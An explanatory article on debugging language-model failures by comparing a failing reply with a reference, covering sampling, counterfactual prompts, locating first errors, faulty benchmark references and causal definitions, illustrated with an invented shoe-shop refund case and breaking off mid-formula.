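# Comparing paired examples to debug a language model, and what the comparison can show about the cause of a failure

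## What a paired comparison is

In a paired comparison, someone debugging a language model takes a case in which the model failed and examines how it differs from a second case. A language model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Systems such as ChatGPT and Claude use one to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. When such a system gives a wrong answer, its developers usually cannot search the program for a faulty line, because the behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers rather than from written rules. But they can compare the wrong answer with a right one, or run the model again without part of its input. The two cases form a pair, and the one used as the standard of comparison is called the reference.

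Pairs are easy to make and also easy to misread, mainly because a language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions.

### How a model writes an answer

A model produces text one token at a time. A token may be a word, a piece of a word or a single character; Anthropic's *Glossary* gives a rough average of 3.5 English characters for its Claude models. At each step, the model takes in the prompt (the instructions, documents and question) and the text it has written so far, then computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. A sampler picks one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

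Developers can often adjust the draw through a setting known as temperature. The software divides every score by the temperature before it applies softmax, as Real Python explains, so that with scores *z* and temperature *T* the probability of token *i* is

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), where the sum runs over all tokens j.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the ratio between them, from 4:1 to 16:1, and raises the more likely token's probability to about 94%. Raising the temperature to 2 reduces the ratio to 2:1 and lowers that probability to about 67%. At temperature 0, the sampler always picks the more likely token.

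A model can give different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature 0, which in theory removes all variation. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post, Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens. They split at the next token, where 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The texts differed because the server processes many users' requests together. The number of requests in a batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. A small rounding difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher, and every later token then builds on the one chosen. When the company replaced the arithmetic routines with versions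 whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

Most developers work with more variation between runs than this. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), which is typical of the evidence on small, older models, found that GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B produced a different text on almost every run at temperature 0.7. Some providers also no longer let developers change the temperature. According to Real Python, Anthropic's API rejects any temperature other than 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6.

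When a model repeats a task, sometimes only the wording changes, but the answer itself can change too. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran GPT-5 three times on the same job of writing test cases for 43 software requirements. The overall success rate stayed close to 96%, yet for 10 of the 43 requirements the number of valid test cases changed from run to run. A steady average therefore doesn't show that the individual cases in a debugging pair would come out the same way on another run.

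### A constructed example

The following example and its numbers are invented. A shoe shop runs a support assistant on a language model. The prompt contains the shop's policy, which allows refunds within 14 days of delivery. It also contains an old email, attached automatically from earlier correspondence, in which an employee mentions 30 days. A customer asks how long she has to return a pair of boots, and the assistant replies that she can get a refund within 30 days of delivery.

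The mistake starts with a single token. Suppose that after the word "within" the model gives "14" a probability of 80% and "30" a probability of 20%, and this time the sampler draws "30". The rest of the reply then follows from that number. If the customer has had the boots for three weeks, the assistant may confirm that she is in time to return them and explain how to print a returns label.

The email is the most obvious possible cause, but not the only one. Many shops offer 30 days, so a model trained on a lot of retail text may tend to give that figure even without the email.

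### Four partners for the failing answer

The developer can set the 30-day reply beside four different things, and each choice holds something different constant.

| Partner | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth response: a reply from the shop's staff giving 14 days | The customer's question and the policy | The writer, and with the writer the wording, length and style |
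| A correct sample: the same model, run again, answers 14 days | The prompt, the model and its settings | The random draws and conditions on the server |
| The model's reply to the prompt without the email | The model, its settings and the rest of the prompt | The email and everything in it, plus the random draws |
| Another model's reply to the same prompt | The prompt | The model, its training and its tokens, often its settings, plus the random draws |

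A ground-truth response is an answer that people accept as correct, usually because somebody wrote or checked it. Comparing the assistant's reply with it shows that the reply is wrong. Annotation software supports this kind of check. Label Studio's *Side-by-Side LLM Output Comparison* is a template that displays two texts next to each other, either two model responses or a response and a ground truth, so that a person can click on the better one. This comparison shows little about how the error came about, because the model never produced the staff member's reply, and most of the differences between the two texts (a greeting, a link to the returns page) will have nothing to do with the refund period.

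A correct sample from the same prompt is closer to the failure. It shows that the model can get from this exact input to the right answer, so the policy was probably not missing or unreadable. The input also cannot explain why one run went wrong and the other did not, because both runs had the same input. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), a work of philosophy, similarly observes that each token constrains the ones after it, so a model can give inconsistent answers to one question in the same context. The email may still have contributed to the failure, for example by raising the probability of "30" from 1% to 20%, but comparing two runs that both contain it cannot show this.

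To test the email, the developer needs a counterfactual prompt, which is the original prompt with one feature deliberately changed. *Understanding Large Language Model Behaviors through Interactive Counterfactual Generation and Analysis* (Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that makes such prompts in batches. The paper's main example is an exam question about a pregnant patient with a burning sensation on urination. The model recommends the antibiotic nitrofurantoin for the original text and ceftriaxone for an altered one. The tool uses grammar to decide which words it can remove together, so removing "neck" from "pain in the neck" also removes "in the" and leaves a readable sentence. An email is easier to remove whole, but doing so removes a date, an employee's name and a friendly tone along with the number, and it shortens the prompt.

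If another model answers the same prompt correctly, the task is feasible with that prompt. The comparison shows much less about why the first model failed, because two models' responses can differ at almost every token, even on the same material. *LLMbench* (Berry, 2026) compares, token by token, responses from Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o to a prompt about an essay by Italo Calvino. The responses had different tokens at 281 positions, and the shorter one was 287 tokens long. Some of these differences come from the counting method, since one extra word early on shifts everything after it. The probabilities also differed. At position 26, Gemini's token had a probability of about 12%, and GPT-4o's had about 49%. If the second model answers "14 days" in the refund case, the developer cannot tell from the pair whether the correct answer came from its training, its settings or chance in sampling.

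### Three questions about a pair

When comparing outputs, it helps to separate three questions that people often confuse: where the outputs differ, whether a given factor causes the difference, and why the model behaves this way in general.

A careful reader needs only the two texts to find where the outputs differ. One reply has "14" where the other has "30", and the reader judges that this difference matters to the customer, while the choice between "boots" and "order" does not.

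A single pair of runs can mislead a developer about whether the email makes a difference. Suppose the email has no effect, and the assistant gives the wrong period in 20% of runs with or without it. A developer who sees one failure, deletes the email and runs the prompt once more will get the right answer four times out of five, and each time the deletion will seem to have worked. The developer needs repeated runs of both prompts. If 20 of 100 runs fail with the email and 1 of 100 fails without it, chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

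Even then, the runs only link the failure to the email as a whole. To narrow down the cause, the developer could swap the email for one of similar length about boot sizes, or change its "30" to "45". If the assistant then promises customers 45 days, it is taking the number from the email.

Several explanations for the model's general behaviour fit the results so far. The model might favour whichever passage comes last in the prompt, or it might give an employee's message more weight than a policy document. All of these predict more failures with the email than without it, so more runs of the same two prompts will not distinguish them, and the developer needs new prompts. For example, moving the email above the policy would separate an effect of position from an effect of authorship. To claim anything about the model beyond boots and refunds, the developer would also have to try other policies,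 customers and stray documents, which is why tools exist for comparing hundreds of pairs.

Cheng and colleagues divide the territory more finely. They take four kinds of question from an earlier catalogue of what users ask about AI systems:

- why the model did or did not give an output;
- what it would give if the text changed in a stated way ("what if");
- which small change would produce a different output ("how to be that");
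- how far the text can change before the output does ("how to still be this").

In the refund case, deleting the email may answer the "how to be that" question. If the assistant still says 30 days when the customer's name, the product and the delivery date all change, that would partly answer "how to still be this". These distinctions are useful, but all four questions concern the model's behaviour around one input. A developer could answer all four for the boots and still not know how the assistant will handle a question about warranties.

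### Where the method comes from

Programmers have long compared a run that works with one that fails, and delta debugging automates this by repeatedly narrowing down the difference between the two. Linguists make a similar comparison with minimal pairs, which are two words that differ in one sound and in meaning, such as "pat" and "bat". Such a pair shows that the difference between the two sounds can change a word's meaning in that language.

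Researchers applied the idea to machine-learning datasets in two well-known projects, in 2019 and 2020. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to rewrite negative film reviews as positive and positive ones as negative. The workers had to keep each review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. One changed the description of a scene from "worst ever" to "wildest ever" and the rating from 3 stars to 8. A neural network trained on the original reviews classified 79.3% of the originals correctly but only 55.7% of the revised reviews, not much better than chance. It had picked up on cues such as a film's genre, which happened to correlate with positive or negative reviews in the data. After training on both sets together, it classified 81.7% of the originals and 92.0% of the revisions correctly.

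For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), specialists made small edits to items from ten existing test sets, usually so that the correct answer changed. In one item, they changed a caption about two dogs to one about two cats and left the photographs unchanged. The original item and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model is consistent on the set only if it gets every item right. On DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic, a leading model of the time scored 79.9 on the original items and 54.2 on the edited ones, and it was consistent on 39% of the sets. The edited items do not seem to have been much harder for people. When the researchers tested themselves on four of the datasets, they scored 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited items.

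Those models are long obsolete, but the logic of the edits still matters for debugging. In a contrast set, the edit changes the right answer, and a model fails if its output stays the same. Deleting the old email instead leaves the correct refund period at 14 days, so any change in the assistant's answer is itself a symptom. Gardner and colleagues regard edits that change the model's output but not the correct answer as almost the reverse of their own method.

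They also warn that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". A contrast set can show that a model mishandles some variation of the original item, but it can't confirm that the model handles them all, because nobody can write out every variation. For example, an assistant that ignores five stray emails may still act on a sixth.

There is usually more than one correct minimal edit. When two of Kaushik and colleagues' workers revised the same review, the places they changed overlapped by only about 25% on average. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) points out that a text often contains several features that bear on the right label, and a person making a small edit may change only a few of them. If a developer deletes the email and the model then gives the correct refund period, the developer has found one change that helps. The policy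 might also be badly worded, but that pair would not show it.

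## Finding where a response departs from the reference

After choosing a reference, the developer lines up the failing answer with it and looks for the divergence point, which is the first difference that affects the task and not just the wording. The developer can then check the probability the model assigned to each version at that point.

### Lining up the two texts

Suppose the assistant wrote "You can return it within 30 days of delivery", and the shop's staff wrote "You can return your boots within 14 days of delivery". Matching the words by position fails here, as it did in LLMbench, because the staff reply has one extra word, which shifts every later word by one position. File-comparison programs avoid this by finding the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Here that series is "You can return … within … days of delivery", which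 leaves two differences, "it" against "your boots" and "30" against "14".

A person or a second language model then decides which differences matter. "It" and "your boots" refer to the same thing, so the developer ignores that difference and marks "30" versus "14" as the divergence point. Small differences in wording need care because a single word can change the customer's deadline, as in "within 14 days of delivery" and "within 14 days of purchase."

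Two replies may also give the same facts in different orders, for example if the staff member starts with the returns label and ends with the deadline. The longest shared series of words is then of little use, so the developer can list the claims in each reply, match them by meaning, and look for the first claim in the failing reply that contradicts its match.

### Reading both probabilities from one prefix

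To see how close the model came to the right answer, the developer cuts off the failing reply just before the divergence point. The remaining text, "You can return it within", is the prefix from which the model continues. The developer gives the model the original prompt and this prefix, then reads the probabilities it computes for "30" and "14". Both numbers have to follow the same prefix, because if the developer read the probability of "14" after the staff member's "return your boots within", the different wording could account for part of the difference between the two probabilities.

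In one hypothetical result, "30" has a probability of 0.55 and "14", the correct number, has 0.40. At a temperature of 1, sampling from this prefix would produce "14" in about 4 runs out of 10. In a second hypothetical result, "30" has a probability of 0.98 and "14" has 0.001. Even 100 draws from the prefix would have only about a 10% chance of producing "14", so running the model again is unlikely to help.

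One correct reply after a prompt edit is weak evidence that the edit helped if the model was already about as likely to be right as wrong, but stronger evidence if the model was almost certain to make the error. The outputs alone may not show which case applies. At temperature 0 the sampler writes "30" every time in both cases, so the developer needs the token probabilities before temperature is applied.

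"14" is also not the only correct continuation. Some of the remaining 0.05 in the first result may belong to "two", as in "two weeks", which would bring the right deadline's total closer to the wrong one's. In the second result only 0.019 is left over, which is too little for any other wording to change the conclusion.

Wording can have a large effect. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) studied multiple-choice tests in which the option with the highest probability counts as the model's answer. They rephrased only the correct options in a set of school science questions, using the phrasing to which the model assigned the highest probability. The accuracy of their smallest English model, which has a billion parameters, rose by about 8 percentage points. When they rephrased only the wrong options, it fell by about 12 points. They found similar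 sensitivity in models with 70 and 120 billion parameters.

Longer continuations bring a further difficulty. The probability of a text *t*₁ … *t*ₙ after a prefix is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed after the tokens before it:

P(t₁ … tₙ | prefix) = p(t₁ | prefix) × p(t₂ | prefix, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | prefix, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

Every factor is at most 1, so a longer continuation tends to score lower regardless of its content. A common correction divides the logarithm of the product by the number of tokens or characters, but this doesn't remove the effect of wording. Janeiro and colleagues trained one model on English text and another on a Spanish translation of it, so both training sets contained the same facts. On the science questions, the English model led by 5.3 points with raw probabilities and by 8.0 after dividing by the number of tokens. When the two models wrote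 out their answers instead, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%.

Their remedy is to write several phrasings of each option and score the option by its most probable phrasing. A developer can do the same with "14 days", "two weeks" and "a fortnight" for one deadline and "30 days" and "a month" for the other. The highest probability is suitable for checking whether the model favours the right deadline in any form, but estimating how often the assistant will state that deadline requires adding up the probabilities of its different phrasings.

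Looking for the place where the model was least confident doesn't require a reference, but it can miss the error, because a model can be confident and wrong, as it is when it gives "30" a probability of 0.98. *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (2026) tested several confidence scores on multi-step reasoning questions. One was P(true), the probability a model assigns to its own statement being true. For three models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4, P(true) distinguished the first wrong step from a correct step 51 to 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The paper's own scoring method did better.

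### Continuing from the corrected word

The developer can now add "14" to the prefix and let the model write the rest. Suppose the customer has had her boots for three weeks. If the model then says that the deadline has passed, the later mistakes in the failing reply probably followed from the wrong number. If it writes "14 days of delivery, so you still have time", it has a separate problem with dates. If it returns to the wrong figure, for instance by adding that the shop sometimes allows 30 days, something still makes that figure likely despite the correction.

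One continuation isn't enough, for the same reason one rerun isn't. The developer should draw perhaps 100 continuations after "14" and another 100 after "30". If 95 of the first group and 2 of the second give the customer the right advice, the number has a large effect on what follows. That result still doesn't explain why the model was more likely to produce "30" than "14".

The forced word may also be one the model would almost never have written. If the model gives "14" a probability of 0.40, the word is on-policy, meaning the model would plausibly have produced it at that point. If the probability is 0.001, the word is off-policy, and the model may treat the rest of the sentence differently from its own text. The same concern applies to any experiment in which someone edits a model's written reasoning.

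Some commercial services don't return token probabilities or don't let a developer write the start of a reply. The developer can instead run the prompt many times and count how often each deadline appears. The count includes replies with other openings, such as "Our policy gives you", so it may not match the probabilities after "You can return it within".

### The first difference, the first error and the point of no return

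The first token that differs, the first false statement and the point after which failure is nearly certain can be in three different places. In another invented case, a customer's boots arrived on 3 March and she asks on 20 March whether she can still return them. The staff reply is: "Your boots arrived on 3 March, 17 days ago. We accept returns within 14 days of delivery, so I'm afraid it is too late." The assistant replies: "The boots arrived on 3 March, 16 days ago. We accept returns within 30 days of delivery, so you still have two weeks."

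The texts differ from the first word, "The" against "Your", but that difference is harmless. The first error is "16", because 17 days have passed. To find out when the reply became almost certain to fail, the developer uses resampling, drawing new continuations from the same model at chosen points in the reply. Here a continuation fails if it tells the customer she can return the boots.

| Text kept from the failing reply | What has just happened | Failures in 100 continuations |
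|---|---|---|
| None | The model has only the prompt | 55 |
| Up to "The" | The wording differs from the reference | 57 |
| Up to "16 days ago" | The reply contains its first error | 56 |
| Up to "30 days" | The reply states the wrong deadline | 99 |

The miscount hardly matters here, because 16 days is also more than 14, and the small differences between the first three counts could be due to chance. The wrong deadline raises the failure rate from 56% to 99%. How serious an error is depends on how the rest of the reply uses it. If the boots had arrived 15 days ago, the same one-day miscount would have put the customer inside the 14-day limit and given her the wrong answer by itself.

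Failure can also become likely before the model writes anything false. Opening a reply with "Thanks for your patience, I have good news" makes a disappointing deadline less probable, and by the time the model reaches "within", it may already give "30" a probability of 0.98. A developer who looks only at the number would miss the effect of the opening. Resampling from earlier points in the reply would show the failure rate rising before the number appears.

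People who debug software agents (language models that carry out tasks over many steps) often look for the decisive step. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the earliest wrong step that, if corrected, would make the run succeed. In the boots example, the decisive step is the wrong deadline, since correcting "16" to "17" would leave the customer with the same bad advice.

### Finding the first wrong step in mathematics

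Researchers have closely studied where errors occur in mathematical solutions, which an expert can check step by step. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 solutions by language models and asked people with doctoral-level training to mark the earliest wrong step in each, or to state that there was none. Wrong steps include incorrect calculations, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts and missing conditions.

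In one problem, the model Qwen2-7B-Instruct had to find a whole number *n* from 0 to 180 for which cos *n*° = cos 568°. It subtracted 360° and correctly got 208°. It then used the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is missing a minus sign, to replace 208° with −28°. Next it changed −28° to 28°, which is valid because cos(−θ) = cos θ. A correct solution would subtract 208° from 360° to get 152°. The annotators marked the false identity as the first error.

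The example also shows why Zheng and colleagues asked only for the earliest error. The step from −28° to 28° follows the rules of trigonometry, but the −28° should not be there, so people can reasonably disagree about whether to call the step correct.

The experts found it hard to agree even on the first error. Three of them examined each solution, and when they disagreed, the researchers added a fourth and if necessary a fifth until three gave the same label. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three experts agreed. Of the remaining flawed solutions to Olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH collection, the first three experts had all agreed on 47.8%. A developer who works alone to mark the first error should therefore expect that a colleague would sometimes mark it in a different place.

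Errors are also common in solutions that reach the right answer. Among solutions with correct final answers, the experts found wrong steps in 3.5% of those for grade-school problems, 18.8% for the harder MATH collection, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. The solutions came from twelve open models released in 2024 or earlier, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems. Still, a developer has good reason to check correct samples before blaming a failure on an error. If the model often makes the same error and still gets the right answer, the error is a poor explanation for the failure.

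More recently, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) separated the two judgements from the start. Annotators decided whether the final answer was correct and, independently, where the reasoning first went wrong. A solution could have a correct answer with an error in the reasoning, or a wrong answer with no clear place where it failed. In a physics example from the instructions, step 2 gives a falling body's starting height as 2*R* when the problem gives *R*. Step 7 makes an unrelated mistake about a displacement, and that mistake determines the numerical answer. Annotators had to mark step 2 because it was the first error, even though correcting it would not fix the mistake in step 7.

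A developer with many failures to examine may ask a language model to mark where each response departs from the reference. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used a prompt that told a model its answer was wrong and asked for the step where the error began, "not just the step where the failure ultimately becomes visible". The prompt warned that reasoning from a misread question can look fine for several steps before the mistake surfaces.

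Models are less accurate at finding the first error than at judging individual steps. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a test on tool-using agents, Gemini 3 Flash Preview judged 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error in only 65.8% of runs. On the visual puzzles of *PRISM-Bench* (2025), the best model found the first wrong step 62.3% of the time, and GPT-5 found it 52.6% of the time. Long runs are even harder. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), the best exact-match rate fell from 63.2% on short scientific runs to 26.8% on long software runs. A model's suggestion can save reading time, but it needs checking against the text.

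Some systems instead estimate a probability after every step. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) treats a solution as valid so far if this estimate is at least 0.5, and places the error at the first step where it falls below that. The result depends on the quality of the estimate. A comparison system trained on pseudo-labels, which stand in for human marks on each step, did very poorly at locating errors on ProcessBench.

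The scoring in these tests also penalizes a system for reporting errors too readily. ProcessBench combines the accuracy *a* on flawed solutions and the accuracy *b* on sound ones as 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*). A system that scores 90% on flawed solutions and 30% on sound ones therefore gets 45%, below the simple average of 60%.

Researchers can avoid disputes over an error's location by planting the error themselves. *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025) used a language model to insert chosen types of error into correct solutions, so the location of each error was known. Planted errors may differ from those that models make unprompted, which is partly why Zheng and colleagues used natural solutions.

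### What a ground-truth response cannot show

A task may have several right answers, so a response can differ from the reference in content without being wrong. The assistant could ask when the boots arrived, or give the last date for a return instead of the number of days, and neither reply would be a mistake. In mathematics, two valid proofs may have nothing in common after the first line. At each difference, the developer therefore has to check whether the model's text is wrong for the task. It helps to keep several accepted answers and compare the failing response with the closest one.

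The staff reply is also likely to be off-policy. If it begins "Hiya, so sorry about the boots!", the model may give most of those words a low probability, although they have nothing to do with refunds. The reference as a whole can therefore have a low probability because its style is unfamiliar. This is another reason to put the staff member's "14" into the assistant's own sentence and compare the probabilities of the two numbers there. A correct sample from the same model, if it produces one, avoids the problem.

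The reference may also be wrong. For example, a staff member might have copied the 14 days from last year's policy. In under 1% of the cases in Zheng and colleagues' data, mostly Olympiad-level problems, a solution disagreed with the official answer but the experts could find nothing wrong with it, which is a likely sign of an incorrect reference. Zheng and colleagues discarded those cases.

### Audits of faulty references

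Faulty references were much more common in two widely used coding tests and a mathematics test that developers relied on in 2026. One of the coding tests, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 problems from real software projects. A model receives a description of a fault and has to change the code to fix it, and hidden tests check whether the change works. Each problem comes with a ground-truth response, which is the change the project's programmers made. Three experts reviewed every candidate problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

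OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers examined each one and found serious flaws in the tests or description of at least 59.4% of the audited problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of the code that a correct solution didn't need. In 18.8%, they checked for functions that the description never mentioned.

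In one problem, a tool called pylint was ignoring type information in Python code. The project's programmers fixed this with a new function named `get_annotation`, and the tests loaded the function by that name. The problem description didn't give the name, so a model could repair the fault completely and still fail the tests because it had named its function differently. Another problem described one fault in the mathematics library sympy, but its tests also covered two others that sympy's programmers had fixed at the same time.

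The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model often failed. It found flaws in about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500, and left 362 unchecked. The higher figure may be more relevant to debugging, though, since a developer also starts from failures. As a model improves, faulty references account for a larger share of its failures. Suppose that 5% of the references in a test are faulty, and that a model fails all of those problems and 10% of the rest. Faulty references then account for about 34% of its failures. If the model improves and fails only 1% of the sound problems, that share rises to about 84%.

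A success can also be misleading if the model saw the problem or its solution in training. OpenAI found signs that this had happened with some of the problems. The tests for one problem required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved the problem and wrote in its reasoning that the parameter had been added around version 4.1 of the software. If a developer compares that success with another model's failure, the difference may be mostly due to what each model memorized, rather than how well it programs.

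OpenAI recommended another test, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that examined the instructions, tests and earlier attempts by models for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents under human supervision then judged 200 of the flagged tasks to be broken (27.4% of the public set), while five software engineers per task, in a separate review, judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so some of those may also be broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent audit of the full set in which 15 to 24% of the tasks were judged unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests.

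Some SWE-Bench Pro tasks have weak tests that an incomplete solution can pass. The human reviewers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the tasks. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%, so if about 30% of the tasks are broken, at least a tenth of all tasks must be both broken and passed. A developer who uses a passing solution as the reference may therefore be comparing a failed response with a solution that is also wrong.

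Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the mathematics test FrontierMath, reviewed all 350 of the test's problems, which expert mathematicians had written and vetted. By May 2026, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. A human review followed, and the corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that 135 problems were corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original set. After the corrections, models scored higher across the board but ranked in a similar order, as Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes. The old errors had evidently caused many correct answers to be marked wrong.

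The fault can also lie in the grading program or the wording of the question. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists corrections of both kinds from January 2026. A fix to the grading program gave five model configurations credit for a problem they had already solved. Another correction changed the wording of a public problem. Several models had correctly answered the question as printed, but the official answer was for the question the writer had meant to ask. When a capable model keeps giving the same "wrong" answer, especially when several models agree on it, the developer should work through the question again before looking for a cause inside the model. Agreement alone doesn't prove the answer right, since models can share a mistake.

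For the refund reply, the policy in the prompt allows 14 days, so the staff reply is right and the assistant is wrong. The developer now knows that the error is in the number after "You can return it within". The model may have copied "30" from the old email, or it may have learned to write "30" from other shops' texts. A probability of 0.98 for "30" fits both explanations equally well.

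## When a difference between two runs shows a cause

The old email is a suspected cause because its figure matches the assistant's. In *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs*, the computer scientist Andreas Zeller calls any difference between a failing run and working runs an "anomaly". An anomaly is a good place to start, but Zeller accepts it as a cause only after someone has changed it and the failure has gone away.

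Suppose the developer deletes the email and the assistant now answers "14 days". The argument that blames the email has three premises:

1. The two runs differed only in the email.
2. The outputs differ by more than chance would produce.
3. The altered prompt is one the model could really face.

If all three hold, the email made the difference in this case.

Each premise rules out a different explanation. If the first is false, perhaps because the shop switched to a newer model on the same day, the new model may have corrected the answer. If the second is false, the assistant might have answered correctly on a second try anyway. The third matters when the developer replaces the email with something odd, such as 400 copies of the letter x, because the assistant may answer differently only because the prompt looks unlike any customer's. Deleting the email is safer, since many customers have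 no earlier correspondence.

The conclusion is about one reply to one customer, so it is a claim about what Halpern (2015) calls actual causality. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, he distinguishes such claims, like "David's 30 years of smoking caused his cancer last year," from general ones like "Smoking causes lung cancer."

Failure rates describe many runs rather than a single one, but they limit how many of the failures could have happened without the email. Suppose the earlier rates of 20 failures in 100 runs with the email and 1 in 100 without it are exact, and a developer runs 100 conversations twice with the same random draws, once with the email and once without. Of the 20 that fail with the email, at most 1 would also fail without it, so the email caused at least 19 of the failures. With rates of 60% and 50%, as many as 50 of the 60 failures might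 have happened anyway. The email would still raise the failure rate, but the developer could not say with any confidence that it caused a particular bad reply.

### Mill's method and the idea of an intervention

The philosopher John Stuart Mill described this form of argument in 1843 and called it the method of difference. It compares a case where an effect occurs with a case where it doesn't. If the two cases share every relevant circumstance except one, and that one is present only where the effect occurs, then that circumstance is a cause of the effect or an indispensable part of the cause.

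In *Making a Difference*, an essay on explanation, the philosopher Peter Lipton points out that the ideal experiment would compare a case with itself. To learn why Smith fell ill, a doctor would like to see the same Smith with one part of his past changed. That is impossible, so the doctor looks for a similar person to compare him with. A developer can get much closer to the ideal by giving the same model the same prompt with the email removed. Zeller notes that programmers in general can rerun a program as often as necessary, whereas historians cannot rerun an election with a different ballot paper.

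Philosophers have also built a theory of causation around such changes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, the basic idea is that if C causes E, then changing C in the right way changes E. Its defenders include James Woodward, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a mathematical version.

Suppose a developer only reads a shop's logs and finds that the model's replies are wrong more often when an old email is attached. The software attaches emails only for customers who have written before, and those customers may ask longer and more complicated questions. So the developer can't tell from the logs whether the email or the questions cause the errors. Rerunning the same prompts with the email deleted can isolate the email's effect, because the questions stay the same.

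In Pearl's version, every variable has an equation that gives its value from the values of other variables. An intervention replaces one of these equations with a fixed value and leaves the others alone. Here it replaces the rule "attach the email if the customer has written before" with "no email" for every customer. Real edits seldom change only one equation.

### Two documents with the same mistake

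The simplest test for a cause is the but-for test, which lawyers also use. Under this test, A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. The test works for the email as long as nothing else in the prompt could produce the same failure.

Suppose the prompt also contains an old help page that gives 30 days, and that either document is enough to mislead the assistant. Suppose too that the assistant always gives the same answer to the same prompt. If the developer deletes only the email, the assistant still answers "30 days", and the same happens if the developer deletes only the help page. Neither document passes the but-for test, although the assistant gives the right answer when both are deleted. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

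In the opposite case, the failure needs two parts of the prompt together. Suppose there is no help page, but the prompt includes an instruction to honour any promise a member of staff has made. Neither the instruction nor the email causes the failure alone, because without the email there is no promise to honour, and without the instruction the assistant follows the policy. With both in the prompt, the assistant says 30 days.

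| What the prompt contains | Email and help page | Email and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 30 days | 30 days |
| Only the email | 30 days | 14 days |
| Only the other text | 30 days | 14 days |
| Neither | 14 days | 14 days |

Deleting the email from the failing prompt tests whether it is necessary for the failure there, and adding it to a working prompt tests whether it is sufficient in that setting. With the help page, the email is sufficient but not necessary, so a developer who only deletes texts will miss it. A developer who only adds texts to a clean prompt will miss it in the case with the instruction, where it is necessary but not sufficient. Testing every combination of two texts takes four prompts, but ten texts would take 1,024.

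The developer may not even know about the instruction. If the shop's software adds it to every conversation, it is present in both members of every pair, and each comparison will point only to the email. Mill described this difficulty using a pendulum. We believe the earth makes it swing, but the method of difference can't establish that, because nobody can observe a pendulum with the earth absent. Looking for what all swinging pendulums have in common doesn't help either, since the sun is always there too. The developer can remove the instruction, but only once someone thinks of it, so it helps to print the complete prompt that reaches the model, including the parts no one on the team wrote for this customer.

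A third arrangement is harder to detect. Suppose the assistant copies "30" from the email whenever the email is there, but otherwise falls back on a habit learned from other shops that also produces "30". Deleting the email doesn't change the answer, even though this "30" came from the email. The earlier test would reveal the source, because changing the email's figure to 45 changes the reply to "45 days". The email was sufficient for the failure but not necessary, since the habit would have produced the same answer without it.

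### What Halpern and Pearl's definition adds

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual causation that covers such cases. Halpern introduces the problem with a well-known story about two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim is just as good, so the bottle would have shattered even without her throw. Her throw fails the but-for test, yet almost everyone would say that she broke the bottle.

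In Halpern's version of the definition, a factor X with actual value x is a cause of an outcome φ if three conditions hold:

- X had the value x, and φ happened.
- There is a different value x′ for X, and a set W of other variables, such that φ would not have happened if X had been x′ while the variables in W kept their actual values w.
- X contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

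In symbols, the second condition is

(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ

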